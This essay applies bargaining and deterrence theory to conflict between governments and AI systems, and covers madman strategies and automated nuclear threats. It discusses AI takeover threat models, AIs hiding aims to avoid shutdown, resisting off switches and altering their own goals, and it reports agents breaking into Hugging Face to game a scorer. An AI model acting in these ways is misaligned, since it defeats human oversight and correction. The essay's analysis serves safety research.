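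Disagreement about who would win could lead to war, including between Schmidt's two drone powers. With fighting costs of 0.1 and 0.05, the bargaining range disappears once the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.15. Goldstein thinks an AI's chances would be exceptionally hard to estimate. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a probability of victory. The fighting might be over information and parts of the internet instead of land, biological weapons might not harm a machine, and there would be no earlier wars between the same kinds of opponent to learn from. Systems that behave predictably in tests can also behave unexpectedly elsewhere.

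An AI's goals are also hard to determine. Developers instill goals in a modern system by rewarding it during training rather than writing them in directly. The system may learn a different goal from the one they intended, or one that matches their intention in training but departs from it in new situations. Goldstein adds that people have little insight into how a trained system will pursue whatever goal it has.

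Goldstein gives three reasons why humans and AIs might disagree about the odds of winning a war against each other, while accepting that they might agree if the war were equally hard for both to predict. First, they may analyse the same data differently. Second, many people may assume that an AI could never be more than a docile tool, and so put their own chance of victory at 1 and see nobody to bargain with. Third, both sides have a reason to bluff, and bluffing works better when nobody has a good estimate to start from.

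Different ways of analysing data could also make both sides too pessimistic. If each put its chance of winning at 0.4, the range of deals both would accept would widen from 0.15 to 0.35. The extra width does little good, because a deal needs only some range, but too much optimism on both sides can eliminate the range entirely. Greater disagreement therefore still raises the risk of conflict, even though it can make both sides either too optimistic or too pessimistic.

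This problem is also harder to fix than secrecy. Two perfectly rational parties who pooled their information would reach the same estimate, but a general staff and an AI looking at the same satellite pictures might not. Fearon suspected that such limits on reasoning caused more disagreements about strength than secrets did. He knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning because an opponent stood firm in a crisis.

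Goldstein applies the idea of *focal points*, solutions that stand out to both sides without discussion, to how far a war would spread. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should limit the war if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human enemies have used shorelines, the distinction between soldiers and civilians, and the distinction between nuclear and other weapons as focal points for limiting war.

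Limits on conflict, such as a rule against bombing cities, work best when both sides have something similar to lose. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, and its data centres may be in human cities. The rule would protect people but give the AI no comparable protection.

Fearon thought it far-fetched that a few states would fail to coordinate in a game like this, since they could talk. A government and an AI could talk too. Goldstein suggests a published "price list", an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, which might match each human city with a cluster of computers. The lack of focal points therefore seems most dangerous in a conflict that moves too fast for negotiation.

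Even without secrets or misunderstandings, a deal may fail because one side is growing stronger. Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down, and Goldstein expects AI systems to produce such shifts. If the AI's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 this year to 0.9 next year, the other side has little reason to trust its promise to keep this year's terms. Some concessions also shift power themselves. For example, an AI that agreed to an off switch would have less to bargain with afterwards.

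To address these causes, Goldstein proposes better tests of the abilities that matter in war, war games, more research into what goes on inside AI models, and systems that analyse data as people do. He would also cap the growth of AI capabilities and restrict the use of AI to improve AI. To create focal points, he suggests separating civilian from military AI systems and perhaps giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. He also wants to make peace more valuable by letting AIs own property, make contracts and take part in democratic politics.

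Better tests would help the two sides agree on *v*, but the government in the worked example already knew *v* and still risked a fight because it didn't know the AI's costs of fighting. Research into a model's internals is more promising because it might reveal motives as well as abilities. Two of Goldstein's other proposals are in tension. He wants AIs to reason like humans so that both sides reach similar estimates, but also to have very different ways of thinking so that they find it hard to combine against us.

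### How much it wants, and what kind of thing

The cost figures in Fearon's model also reflect how much each side values the prize. A cost of 0.05 could mean that a fight would barely damage the AI, or that it would suffer badly but wants the data centres very much. Either way, the government knows that the AI wants data centres and is unsure only how hard it will fight for them. But a government could also be wrong about what the AI wants.

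Suppose a government and an AI must settle who uses the data centres and whether people may delete the AI's stored earlier versions. The government puts 0.9 of its total value on the data centres and 0.1 on being free to delete the old versions. The AI puts 0.2 on the data centres and 0.8 on keeping the old versions. If they split both issues evenly, each side gets 0.5. If the government takes the data centres and the AI gets a guarantee that its old versions will be kept, the government gets 0.9 and the AI gets 0.8.

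Compensation can settle a dispute only if the side offering it knows what the other will accept. A government that thinks the AI cares only about data centres will never offer it something else in exchange for them, and may go to war over machines that the AI would willingly have given up.

A government that doesn't know what an AI wants also can't tell what the AI would see as a threat. It might threaten to cut the power to an AI that doesn't mind being switched off, which would have no effect. It might also delete a few old versions as routine maintenance and find that the AI treats this as an attack. And it can't guard what the AI is after if it doesn't know what that is.

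An AI has less reason to lie about what kind of thing it wants when telling the truth makes a trade possible. It might still pretend to want data centres so that it could give up its claim to them in return for better terms. An AI whose real aim would alarm people has a much stronger reason to hide that aim, because an honest answer could lead them to shut it down.

People may have to infer an AI's motive after it has done damage. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* relayed an early account that the agents wanted to steal the answers to a hacking test. The motive looked different after METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found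 a way to coordinate*, many agents believed their tasks were impossible and looked for ways round the automated scorer. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes the break-in as part of their research into exploiting the scorer. Hiding the answers would protect against the first motive but not the second. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied to them.

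### Whether an AI could prove what it wants

On a hopeful view, AI systems could solve this problem better than people can by letting the other side inspect a copy. If the copy revealed what the AI wanted and how much it would lose in a fight, the government could make an offer that suited the AI's true type.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask why intelligent, rational agents would end up with an outcome they all like less than some alternative. They argue that ability alone may not be enough to prevent such outcomes. Disclosure works only if the government can check that the copy is genuine and can understand what it finds. Both sides also need to adopt the method before a crisis, when rivals may be reluctant to expose themselves. Even perfect disclosure won't help if one side wants conflict for its own sake or if the two sides aim for incompatible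 deals.

The AI must also hide its weak points while it reveals its motives, like the country that kept inspectors out of its bases. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had good intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. Fearon explains that Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply said its chances were better than Russia thought, and that a full explanation would have exposed the plan of attack.

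In the data-centre example, universal disclosure would work well. Suppose that *h* is 0.30 and that the government promises 0.46 to any AI that proves its costs are low. If every low-cost AI can prove this, the government can infer that any AI that stays silent has high costs. It offers the silent ones 0.20, nobody fights, and its average payoff rises from 0.55 to about 0.62. High-cost AIs get 0.20 instead of the safe offer of 0.45, so they have good reason to oppose the scheme.

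Partial disclosure can cause more fighting than no disclosure. Suppose only half of the low-cost AIs can prove their type. Out of every 100 AIs, 35 do so, which leaves 30 with high costs and 35 with low costs that can't prove it. The chance that a silent AI has high costs is now 46 per cent, above the 37.5 per cent threshold. The government therefore offers the silent AIs 0.20, and the 35 with low costs fight, whereas none did before. The government's average payoff still rises slightly, to about 0.57, so it has no selfish reason to prevent this.

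If others can read an AI's goals, the AI also has a reason to change them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AGI might change its goals to bargain, promise or threaten more effectively, provided that others can at least partly observe the result. A high-cost AI that made itself care less about the damage from a fight would raise the offer it receives from 0.20 to 0.45, and an inspection would confirm that the change was real. The government could then predict the AI's behavior accurately, but the AI would be more dangerous than before.

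### Signals that cost something

An AI that can't prove its type directly may still reveal it through what it is willing to give up or risk. A *costly signal* separates types if sending it is worthwhile for one type but not for another. Fearon's examples include building weapons and mobilising troops.

A signal doesn't reliably reveal an AI's type just because sending it requires a sacrifice. Suppose the government would offer 0.50 to an AI it knew would lose little by fighting, and 0.30 to one it knew would lose a lot. An AI that would lose a lot would give up as much as 0.20 to pass for the other type. But an AI that would lose little could get 0.45 by fighting, so it would give up at most 0.05 to be recognised. If the signal requires the same sacrifice from both types, any sacrifice large enough to deter the imitator would also deter the AI it is imitating.

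A risk of war can separate high-cost AIs from low-cost ones, because a fight hurts a high-cost AI much more. If sending the signal carries a two-in-three chance of starting a fight, a high-cost AI expects 0.30 from sending it and gains nothing by bluffing. A low-cost AI expects about 0.47, which is still better than 0.45. The government learns which type it faces, but if seven AIs in ten have low costs, about 47 per cent of encounters end in a fight, whereas the safe offer would have avoided every fight. This is an extreme case of Fearon's warning that costly signals may increase the danger of war.

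These signals show that an AI is willing to fight. An AI that wants people to leave it running has the different problem of showing restraint. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study this problem for states, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that the rivals don't attack first. Much of their reasoning also applies to an AI that is growing stronger, though they didn't test it on one.

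Suppose an AI values being left running at 10. A restrained AI wants nothing more, while an aggressive one also expects to gain 40 by seizing control later. If the AI has to give up resources now to win people's trust, the restrained type will give up as much as 10 and the aggressive type as much as 50. The aggressive AI will make any sacrifice the restrained one would, so making such a sacrifice doesn't show that an AI is restrained. Patell and Guest find the same problem with signals that require a state to make a series of sacrifices over time, whatever it does later.

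A penalty that falls only on betrayal works better. If it were more than 40, the aggressive AI would have no reason to seize control. States try to create such penalties by making public promises, but voters may not punish a leader for deceiving an enemy, and a state that dominates the world can ignore foreign opinion. Patell and Guest suggest a form of escrow instead. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host country could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word.

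These penalties become less effective as the AI grows more powerful. If control later becomes worth 400 to the AI, a forfeit of 50 won't deter it, and it may be strong enough to take the forfeit back by force. The AI's type can also change, since its intentions may shift when its developer retrains it, just as a government's may shift when its personnel change. Even an honest signal of restraint can therefore become outdated.

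### Closing off options

The other approach is to remove the dangerous option, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. A state might build only AI systems that lack the abilities needed to overpower a rival, or systems that refuse to use those abilities no matter who asks. It might also build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack.

If an AI can safely refuse such a limit, accepting it can reveal the AI's type, because a restrained AI gives up nothing it wants and an aggressive one gives up 40. If people will shut down any AI that refuses, the aggressive type accepts too, since it keeps the 10 it gets from running. Acceptance then doesn't reveal the AI's goals, but that matters less if the limit holds, because people who know an AI can't seize control don't need to know whether it wants to.

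This is difficult to know because, as Patell and Guest point out, a rival would have to check both that the known AI systems have the promised limits and that no secret systems exist. An AI without any obviously dangerous skill could still help invent a weapon, and a limited system could help build an unlimited successor. Making the limits permanent would also be dangerous, because people might need to correct a mistake in the system's goals.

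A guarantee doesn't have to be perfect to prevent a war. Suppose a government would lose 5 in benefits by shutting an AI down and 100 if the AI seized control, and it thinks the AI is 20 per cent likely to attempt a seizure and succeed. Its expected loss from leaving the AI running is 20, so it shuts the AI down. A limit that would block four out of five of these attempts cuts the expected loss to 4, which is less than the loss from a shutdown, so the government can leave the AI running without finding out what it wants.

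## Uncertainty about whether the AI is rational

In the bargaining over the data centres, the AI always chose what was best for it, and the government was unsure only about its goals and costs. Real systems also make mistakes and sometimes do things that serve no goal anyone can identify. An opponent who suspects this has to decide whether it makes the system's threats more dangerous or less worth obeying. The system's owner may even encourage the suspicion, hoping that opponents will give way to a system that seems ready to act regardless of the consequences. Nearly all the research on this "madman strategy" is about human leaders.

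### Two meanings of madness

Ellsberg followed his lecture on blackmail with another, *The Political Uses of Madness*, on 26 March 1959. The lecture compared his unpredictable blackmailer with one who has abnormal payoffs. The second blackmailer reasons well, but from values his victim wouldn't expect, such as caring only about total victory.

Game theorists would call the blackmailer with strange values rational, because he picks the best option given what he wants. Only the unpredictable blackmailer is irrational in the strict sense. People in a crisis tend to call both mad, but the difference matters to an opponent, who can predict the blackmailer with strange values very well after learning what he wants. Learning what the unpredictable blackmailer wants may not help much.

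Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant the theory as a warning about how America's enemies might behave. History News Network likewise found no civilian strategist of the late 1950s who recommended a madman strategy, although several analysed and criticised the idea. Richard Nixon, who was keener on the theory, named it when he told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he "might do anything to stop the war".

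In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, McManus expands Ellsberg's distinction into four types by also considering how much of a leader's behavior the madness affects. A leader may have extreme preferences, such as very little aversion to war, or may sometimes act without weighing the consequences, usually out of anger. Either trait may be limited to one issue or set of circumstances, or it may affect everything the leader does. Opponents' beliefs about these traits are what matter, whether or not they are accurate.

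| | Extreme preferences | Doesn't weigh consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **On one issue or when provoked** | Helpful (Hitler, 1938) | Potentially helpful (Khrushchev, 1958–59) |
| **In everything** | Harmful (Saddam Hussein) | Harmful (Qaddafi, 1980s) |

She expects extreme preferences on a single issue to help most, because they make the threat believable without casting doubt on the promise of peace. In the example of the disputed strait, they raise *p* without changing *q*. The opponent can give way on that issue without expecting the same demands on every other issue.

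A leader who is extreme about everything will keep making demands. Suppose that a country loses 10 by giving in to a demand and 40 by fighting. If the leader will make only one demand, the country should give in. But if every concession has an 80 per cent chance of bringing another demand just as large, the expected loss from always giving in is 10 divided by 0.2, or 50, and the country does better to fight at once. It has even more reason to fight if each concession makes the leader stronger.

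A bad temper is less useful in bargaining than an obsession because nobody can be sure that defying a bad-tempered leader will lead to war. If defiance carries a 10 per cent risk of war, a government willing to run only a 5 per cent risk will concede, but one willing to run a 20 per cent risk won't. A leader who may attack with or without provocation gives neither government much reason to concede.

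### Four leaders who seemed mad

In September 1938, Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the part of Czechoslovakia where most of the ethnic Germans lived. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, had called him "half mad", but after meeting him reported "no signs of insanity" to the cabinet. Chamberlain was certain, though, that a refusal would mean war. Hitler also assured him that this was his last territorial ambition in Europe, and Chamberlain told colleagues that he believed it. McManus thinks Chamberlain may have exaggerated his trust to win support for the Munich Agreement, but argues that he would have needed to do so only if the point mattered. Hitler's apparent obsession won him the Sudetenland partly because the British hoped it was limited to that territory, but within six months he had occupied Prague.

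Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, threatened in November 1958 to end Western military access to West Berlin within six months. Western officials mostly thought he understood how terrible a war would be. The British ambassador called him "a normal human being" and pointed out that he had lost a son in the Second World War. But officials worried about his temper. In 1956 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had described him as drunk much of the time and capable of acting without calculating the consequences. The British wanted to make concessions, but President Eisenhower thought backing down would gravely damage America's position. Khrushchev dropped the ultimatum in September 1959.

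British intelligence described Saddam Hussein as "a judicious political calculator" who was driven to expand his power and inclined to take risks. The Clinton administration thought he could be contained. Officials under George W. Bush concluded that he would never be satisfied and that nobody could deter him, so letting weapons inspectors back in late 2002 didn't save him from invasion. Judgments of a leader's type therefore depend partly on who is making them.

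Ronald Reagan called Muammar al-Qaddafi the "mad dog of the Middle East". American officials believed he had mood swings with no outside cause, and some blamed disease or drugs. In 1986, after the bombing of a Berlin discotheque, the United States attacked Libyan targets that included the barracks where he lived. The White House had prepared a statement calling his death "a fortunate by-product" in case the bombs killed him. Reagan said publicly that the raid would give Qaddafi reasons to change his behaviour, but McManus doubts this was a serious motive, since threats and rewards only influence someone who weighs them.

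The four outcomes fit McManus's predictions, but one case of each type is weak evidence. Iraq and Libya were also far weaker than the United States, which could attack them without risking much at home, whereas Britain in 1938 faced a powerful Germany. That difference alone might explain why madness seemed to help in one case and not in the others. McManus accepts that other causes contributed and claims only that the cases make her theory plausible.

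### The value of seeming immovable

The mathematical case for a stubborn reputation is stronger than the historical one. Suppose two players know they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly a hundred times. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round. Nothing they do in the ninety-ninth round can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a small chance that one player mechanically copies the other's last move can change this result. A selfish player then gains by behaving like the copier, and the two can cooperate until near the end.

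Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, applied this kind of reasoning to bargaining. In their model, some bargainers are immovable, meaning that they always demand a fixed share, accept any offer at least that large and reject all others. The rest would settle for less but can pretend to be immovable. Once one of them stops pretending, the other side has no reason to compromise, so the dispute becomes a waiting contest in which each side hopes the other will give in first.

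The numbers below come from the simplified version in Levin (2006), *Bargaining and Reputation*. Two sides, A and B, are dividing a prize worth 1, and each demands 0.6. One of them has to give in and take 0.4. Delay reduces the value of any settlement at a rate of 10 per cent a week.

If A waits a week instead of giving in, it loses about 0.04, a tenth of the 0.4 it would get by giving in now. If B gives in first, A gains an extra 0.2. A's expected gain from waiting equals its loss when B gives in at a rate of 0.04 divided by 0.2, or 0.2 a week. If B gave in more often, A would always wait, and if B gave in less often, A would give in immediately. The same holds with the sides reversed, so in equilibrium each side gives in at a rate of 0.2 a week.

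Each week without a concession makes both sides look more likely to be immovable. If each starts with a 0.10 chance of being immovable, any side that was going to give in has done so after about 11.5 weeks. More than half of such disputes end within two weeks, but one in a hundred never ends because both sides are immovable. If the prize is worth 1, a side that is only pretending to be immovable expects 0.40, the same as it would get by conceding at the start. Two pretenders together expect 0.80, so a fifth of the prize's value is lost to delay.

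Now suppose that the chance of being immovable is 0.10 for A but only 0.01 for B. At the same concession rate, B would be certain that A is immovable after 11.5 weeks, while A would need 23 weeks to be certain about B. B would give in as soon as it was certain, so it can't hold out for 23 weeks. In the only equilibrium, B gives in at the very start with probability 0.9. If it doesn't, the chance that it is immovable rises from 0.01 to 0.10, the same as A's, and the bargaining continues from there. A expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, while B still expects 0.40.

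The table shows what happens when B always demands 0.6 and the other numbers vary.

| Chance A is immovable | Chance B is immovable | A's demand | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A does as well with a 0.01 chance of being immovable as with a 0.10 chance, provided that B's chance is a tenth of A's in both cases. So a possibility that both sides consider very unlikely can still decide who gives in. But if A raises its demand to 0.8, it loses its whole advantage, because B has more to lose by conceding and holds out longer. A is then only B's equal, even though it is still ten times as likely to be immovable.

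Patience also helps. Abreu and Gul show that as the chance of immovable types shrinks towards zero, and if both sides can choose among many demands, delay disappears and the shares become inversely proportional to the two sides' impatience. An AI that lost value from delay half as fast as a government would get two-thirds of the prize. Whether AI systems would be more patient than governments probably depends on the system. One that its developer plans to replace next month could be very impatient.

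In a model by Ekmekci and Zhang (2021), truly stubborn players issue an ultimatum whenever they can, while the others may bluff, wait or concede. Being able to issue an ultimatum can speed up or slow down how quickly a player builds a reputation for stubbornness, so it may hurt that player. A player who could have issued one but apparently hasn't seems less likely to be stubborn.

People seem to play roughly as the theory predicts. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) added obstinate types to a laboratory version of the game and found that subjects imitated them.

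None of this proves that general madness helps a bargainer. The model assumes that an immovable bargainer who gets 0.6 takes it and stops, so the other side can be certain that conceding will end the dispute. A madman has trouble giving that assurance. The immovable bargainer is therefore much more like McManus's leader with extreme preferences on one issue than like Qaddafi as Reagan saw him.

### Three premises of the madman argument

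The madman argument holds only if opponents believe the leader is mad, expect harsher punishment for defiance because of this, and still trust the leader to leave them alone if they comply.

Few leaders acquire a reputation for madness. McManus wrote for Good Authority that the press accused fewer than 8 per cent of the leaders in office between 1986 and 2010 of insanity even once, and fewer than 2 per cent with any regularity. Seitz and Talmadge (2025) argue in *Why Trump’s Madman Act Doesn’t Work* that reputations form early and that a leader has to behave erratically, with complete disregard for the consequences, to be convincing. Khrushchev couldn't sustain his reputation. By 1959 a State Department report had described his mood swings as strategic, and Nixon, then vice-president, decided they were an act.

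President Trump has had similar trouble with his tariffs, according to Seitz and Talmadge. He retreated from the most extreme ones when markets fell in April 2025, and some on Wall Street reportedly began using the acronym TACO, for "Trump Always Chickens Out".

Fortune (2026) argues that Nixon's pretense of irrationality depended on conditions that mostly no longer exist. Diplomats and intelligence analysts filtered what each side saw of the other, so a president could seem unhinged without the public immediately dissecting his behavior. Soviet leaders were cautious and feared a miscalculation. The pretense also had to be an exception for a country that normally showed restraint. This last condition fits research McManus cites on the Berlin crisis, which found that anger carried more weight when it came from leaders who were usually calm.

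There is better support for the claim that seeming mad makes threats more frightening. CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox?*, which summarizes McManus's talk on her later surveys and experiments, accepts this claim. *Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz, 2023) found in five survey experiments that perceived madness gave a leader limited advantages against foreign adversaries. McManus also cites psychological studies in which negotiators who showed anger or changeable emotions won concessions, and a model by Avidit Acharya and Edoardo Grillo in which a rational leader can sometimes gain by pretending to be crazy.

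But opponents can only respond to a threat if they understand the demand. In 1969 Nixon put some nuclear forces on alert to get the Soviet Union to press North Vietnam to negotiate. Seitz and Talmadge explain that Moscow eventually noticed the alert but couldn't tell what it was for, and may have connected it with a border conflict between the Soviet Union and China. Canada faces a similar but less frightening problem. Trump has justified tariffs on it by citing its defence spending, fentanyl smuggling and its trading practices, so Canadians can't easily tell which concession would satisfy him.

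A leader's own public may also object to him seeming mad. Schwartz found that this does significant political harm at home, which could cancel the gains abroad. Responsible Statecraft gives this as a key reason Nixon hid his madman strategy from Americans. Such secrecy is difficult because the leader has to convince a foreign government that he is mad without letting his own voters find out.

The third premise, that the promise of restraint survives, has the weakest support. *Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2019) measured leaders' reputations from news reports and compared them with records of disputes in which one state threatened or used force against another. The estimates here use her corrected results (McManus 2020), which fix an error in one variable.

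Her main analysis of deterrence covers 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders. The average risk that one leader in a pair starts a dispute with the other is 0.7 per cent. For a pair with that average risk, the estimates imply a risk of about 1.1 per cent if the potential target has a slight reputation for madness, and about 6 per cent if the reputation is strong. Other states were therefore more likely to challenge leaders who seemed mad.

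McManus also studied 759 disputes that had already begun. The target responded with military action or threats 42 per cent of the time. The estimated rate was about 59 per cent when the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness. A reputation for slight madness made no clear difference overall, but it seemed to help weaker countries. If a leader's state held a fifth of the two states' combined military capabilities, the estimated chance of resistance fell from 42 to roughly 15 per cent. She suggests that opponents fear a slightly mad leader less when he lacks the power to exploit their concessions.

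The crisis result is much less reliable than the deterrence result. The deterrence result holds when she leaves out quotations, uses only non-American news sources or compares similar leaders, although twelve of the twenty observations that influence it most involve Saddam Hussein. Only about fourteen of the 759 disputes behind the crisis result were started by a leader with a strong reputation for madness, and the effect disappears when she averages reputations over five or ten years.

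It is also hard to tell cause from effect. Journalists may call a leader mad because he is already heading for war. McManus measures reputation a year before the dispute and controls for how many disputes the leader has recently started. This helps, but a long quarrel can still produce both the reputation and the next dispute. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning whether a leader is described as mad. But respondents face no danger from the leader afterwards, and McManus explains the failures of leaders seen as mad mainly by the fear of what they will do next.

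Seitz and Talmadge are more critical than Schwartz, and they argue from cases rather than estimates. They attribute the concessions Trump has won, such as those from Britain, to American economic strength rather than his erratic manner. They may be right, but a handful of negotiations is too few to separate the two explanations. Their Canadian example is stronger evidence about assurance. Canada agreed to replace the NAFTA trade agreement in Trump's first term, and he has since reopened the replacement, which gives a country in Canada's position good reason to hold out.

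The evidence suggests that seeming mad can make a threat more believable, but it usually does more to undermine the promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. The most likely exceptions are an obsession with a narrow issue and, on weaker evidence, a slight reputation for madness in a weak state.

### Whether an AI can feign madness

Those findings are about people, so applying them to AI systems requires inference. Google's Gemini did deliberately use unpredictability in Payne's simulated crises. But opponents may be able to examine a copy of an AI system, which they can't do with a leader's mind, so the system could lose the opacity that Fortune thinks Nixon needed.

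Suppose the owner of the missile system hints that it is unstable, and the captain obtains a faithful copy. If the copy does not fire in any of 100 simulated intrusions, he can be 95 per cent confident that it fires on fewer than 3 per cent of intruders. That is enough to disprove the pretence if his critical risk is 10 per cent. If being fired on would mean the destruction of his country, his critical risk might be one in a thousand, and he would need about 3,000 simulated intrusions without a shot to be equally confident. A pretence of slight madness is therefore hardest to disprove when the stakes are highest, which is also when Ellsberg thought a small chance of war would be enough to make a threat work.

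An AI system's erratic behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence of irrationality than a leader's outburst, because a system that recognises the test risks nothing by acting erratically. To seem irrational, Khrushchev had to lose his temper in front of real ambassadors, which risked war.

The owner could also make the madness real by training the system to value one thing, such as control of the strait, above everything else. Testing would then confirm the threat, and McManus expects this kind of madness, an extreme preference on a single issue, to help most. Opponents would still need to know that the system wasn't extreme on other issues. Chamberlain could only ask Hitler about this, whereas a captain with a copy of the system could test its behaviour on a hundred other issues, though not on ones that nobody has thought of.

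If the owner can override the system, opponents have to believe that the owner is mad as well. An independent AI has no owner to overrule it, but it faces the worse problem that people who think it is mad are likely to shut it down, just as other states challenged the leaders in McManus's data. Owners would probably also face domestic disapproval similar to what Schwartz describes, because few customers or voters want an unstable system working for them.

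### Moods, oddities and errors

A trained system's odd behaviour should be more stable in some respects than a leader's moods. A language model's weights normally stay the same between updates, and the model, unlike a leader, can't get drunk. If it reacts violently to a particular kind of message, every copy given the same message and instructions will tend to do the same. An opponent who discovered the trigger could avoid it, and would learn that the seemingly irrational behaviour had a narrow cause.

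Even with fixed weights, a model can act differently if its instructions change, the conversation gets longer or it happens to choose different words at random. Its owner can also replace it overnight, and what opponents have learned about it over a year may be of little help in predicting its successor. A human leader's temper is harder to predict from day to day, but the same leader usually stays in office for several years. An AI's oddities may therefore be easier to map than a leader's at any given moment, but that knowledge may go out of date sooner.

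Telling a real error from a faked one is harder, but real errors don't normally depend on whether they are useful. A faulty sensor misreads fishing boats as well as warships, even when nobody is negotiating. A system pretending to be faulty has a reason to act strangely when an opponent is watching and there is a concession to win. Suppose a captain thinks a system is equally likely to be faulty or pretending, and that a faulty system would act wildly in 5 per cent of all runs, while a pretending one would never do so when it had nothing to gain. If he sees no wild behaviour in 60 runs where the system has nothing to gain, the probability of a real fault falls from 50 to about 4 per cent.

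A clever pretender could fake errors in those runs too. Faking them in a simulation does it no harm, but in real operations it would have to damage its own interests regularly to keep up the pretence. The captain should therefore give more weight to mistakes that hurt the system or its owner. He also has to consider that an owner might order an attack and blame the software. Logs that an outsider can check and the owner can't alter would help with both kinds of deception.

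The captain can ignore a pose, but a system with a real fault may fire on him even if he stays out of the strait. Such a fault resembles the general madness that McManus found harmful, because obedience gives little protection against it. Letting opponents believe that the system is faulty may make its threats more frightening, but it also gives them a reason to destroy the system. Even an owner who cares only about winning concessions would usually do better to fix such faults and let opponents verify the repair.

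## Handing the threat to an automated system

An owner who threatens a missile strike but can still call it off may struggle to convince anyone that he would go through with it, because the strike would start a war he doesn't want. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, argue that he could make the threat more credible by leaving the decision to a computer, which won't factor in the harm of a war unless someone has programmed it to. They compare this to a driver in a game of chicken throwing away his steering wheel.

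The difficulty is greatest with nuclear threats, since using a nuclear weapon against another nuclear power invites nuclear retaliation. Charles de Gaulle asked whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris". A leader can make such a threat more believable by publicly staking his reputation on it, by putting missiles on high alert, or by letting junior officers launch them, as American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in various circumstances. But in each case a person still has to decide to launch, and may refuse.

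In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that responds automatically to a nuclear attack and that nobody can switch off. Strangelove explains that this makes it "completely credible, and convincing". But the Soviet government hasn't announced the machine yet, so it doesn't deter the American general who orders his bombers to attack.

Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that automation still involves human choice, since someone has to design the machine and switch it on, and may be able to override it. The opponent therefore has to judge whether the machine is really on and whether anyone can still turn it off, rather than whether the leader would really fire. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that if nobody can recall a weapon, leaders also don't have to stay resolute, but the weapon's preset goals then determine whether a crisis escalates.

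### What Perimeter automated

The closest real counterpart to the doomsday machine is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the Soviet leadership. If there was none, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

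Horowitz notes that accounts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most accounts, it would also fire communication rockets to transmit launch orders to commanders elsewhere. The American system for sending launch orders was partly automated, but a person had to activate it first.

Perimeter automated the detection of an attack, the check on the leadership and the transfer of authority. People decided when to switch it on, and according to Schwartz and Horowitz, an officer still had to launch the missiles. He might have refused, but he would have been deciding after a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, with no superior to ask.

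Perimeter also addressed a different doubt from de Gaulle's. An enemy could be fairly sure that Soviet leaders would want to retaliate for a nuclear attack, but might hope to kill them before they could give the order. Perimeter made retaliation possible after their deaths. It did little to strengthen the credibility of a Soviet nuclear threat over a smaller quarrel abroad.

Perimeter's two conditions made a mistaken launch less likely. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack that wasn't happening. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the computer was wrong and reported a malfunction. A false warning like that would not have been enough to trigger Perimeter, which required an actual explosion and a dead communications link. A machine that launched as soon as its sensors reported an attack would have had neither of these safeguards,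 and no officer to judge whether the warning was real.

### A Russian threat over Estonia

No fully automated nuclear threat is on record, so Schwartz and Horowitz invented one and asked people in Britain how they would respond. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces there or send strike aircraft against them. This first version of the warning is ambiguous because it doesn't mention using nuclear weapons.

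Respondents then read a version in which Putin explicitly threatens that, at the first sign of missiles or strike aircraft, Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries. Putin makes the final decision in one form of the threat, while in the other Russia's AI systems launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect the forbidden action. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order and, in the automated form, that the system is on.

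Study 1, in September 2023, surveyed 800 UK citizens, about half of whom read each version of the explicit threat. After the ambiguous warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat of either kind, 56 per cent thought so. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

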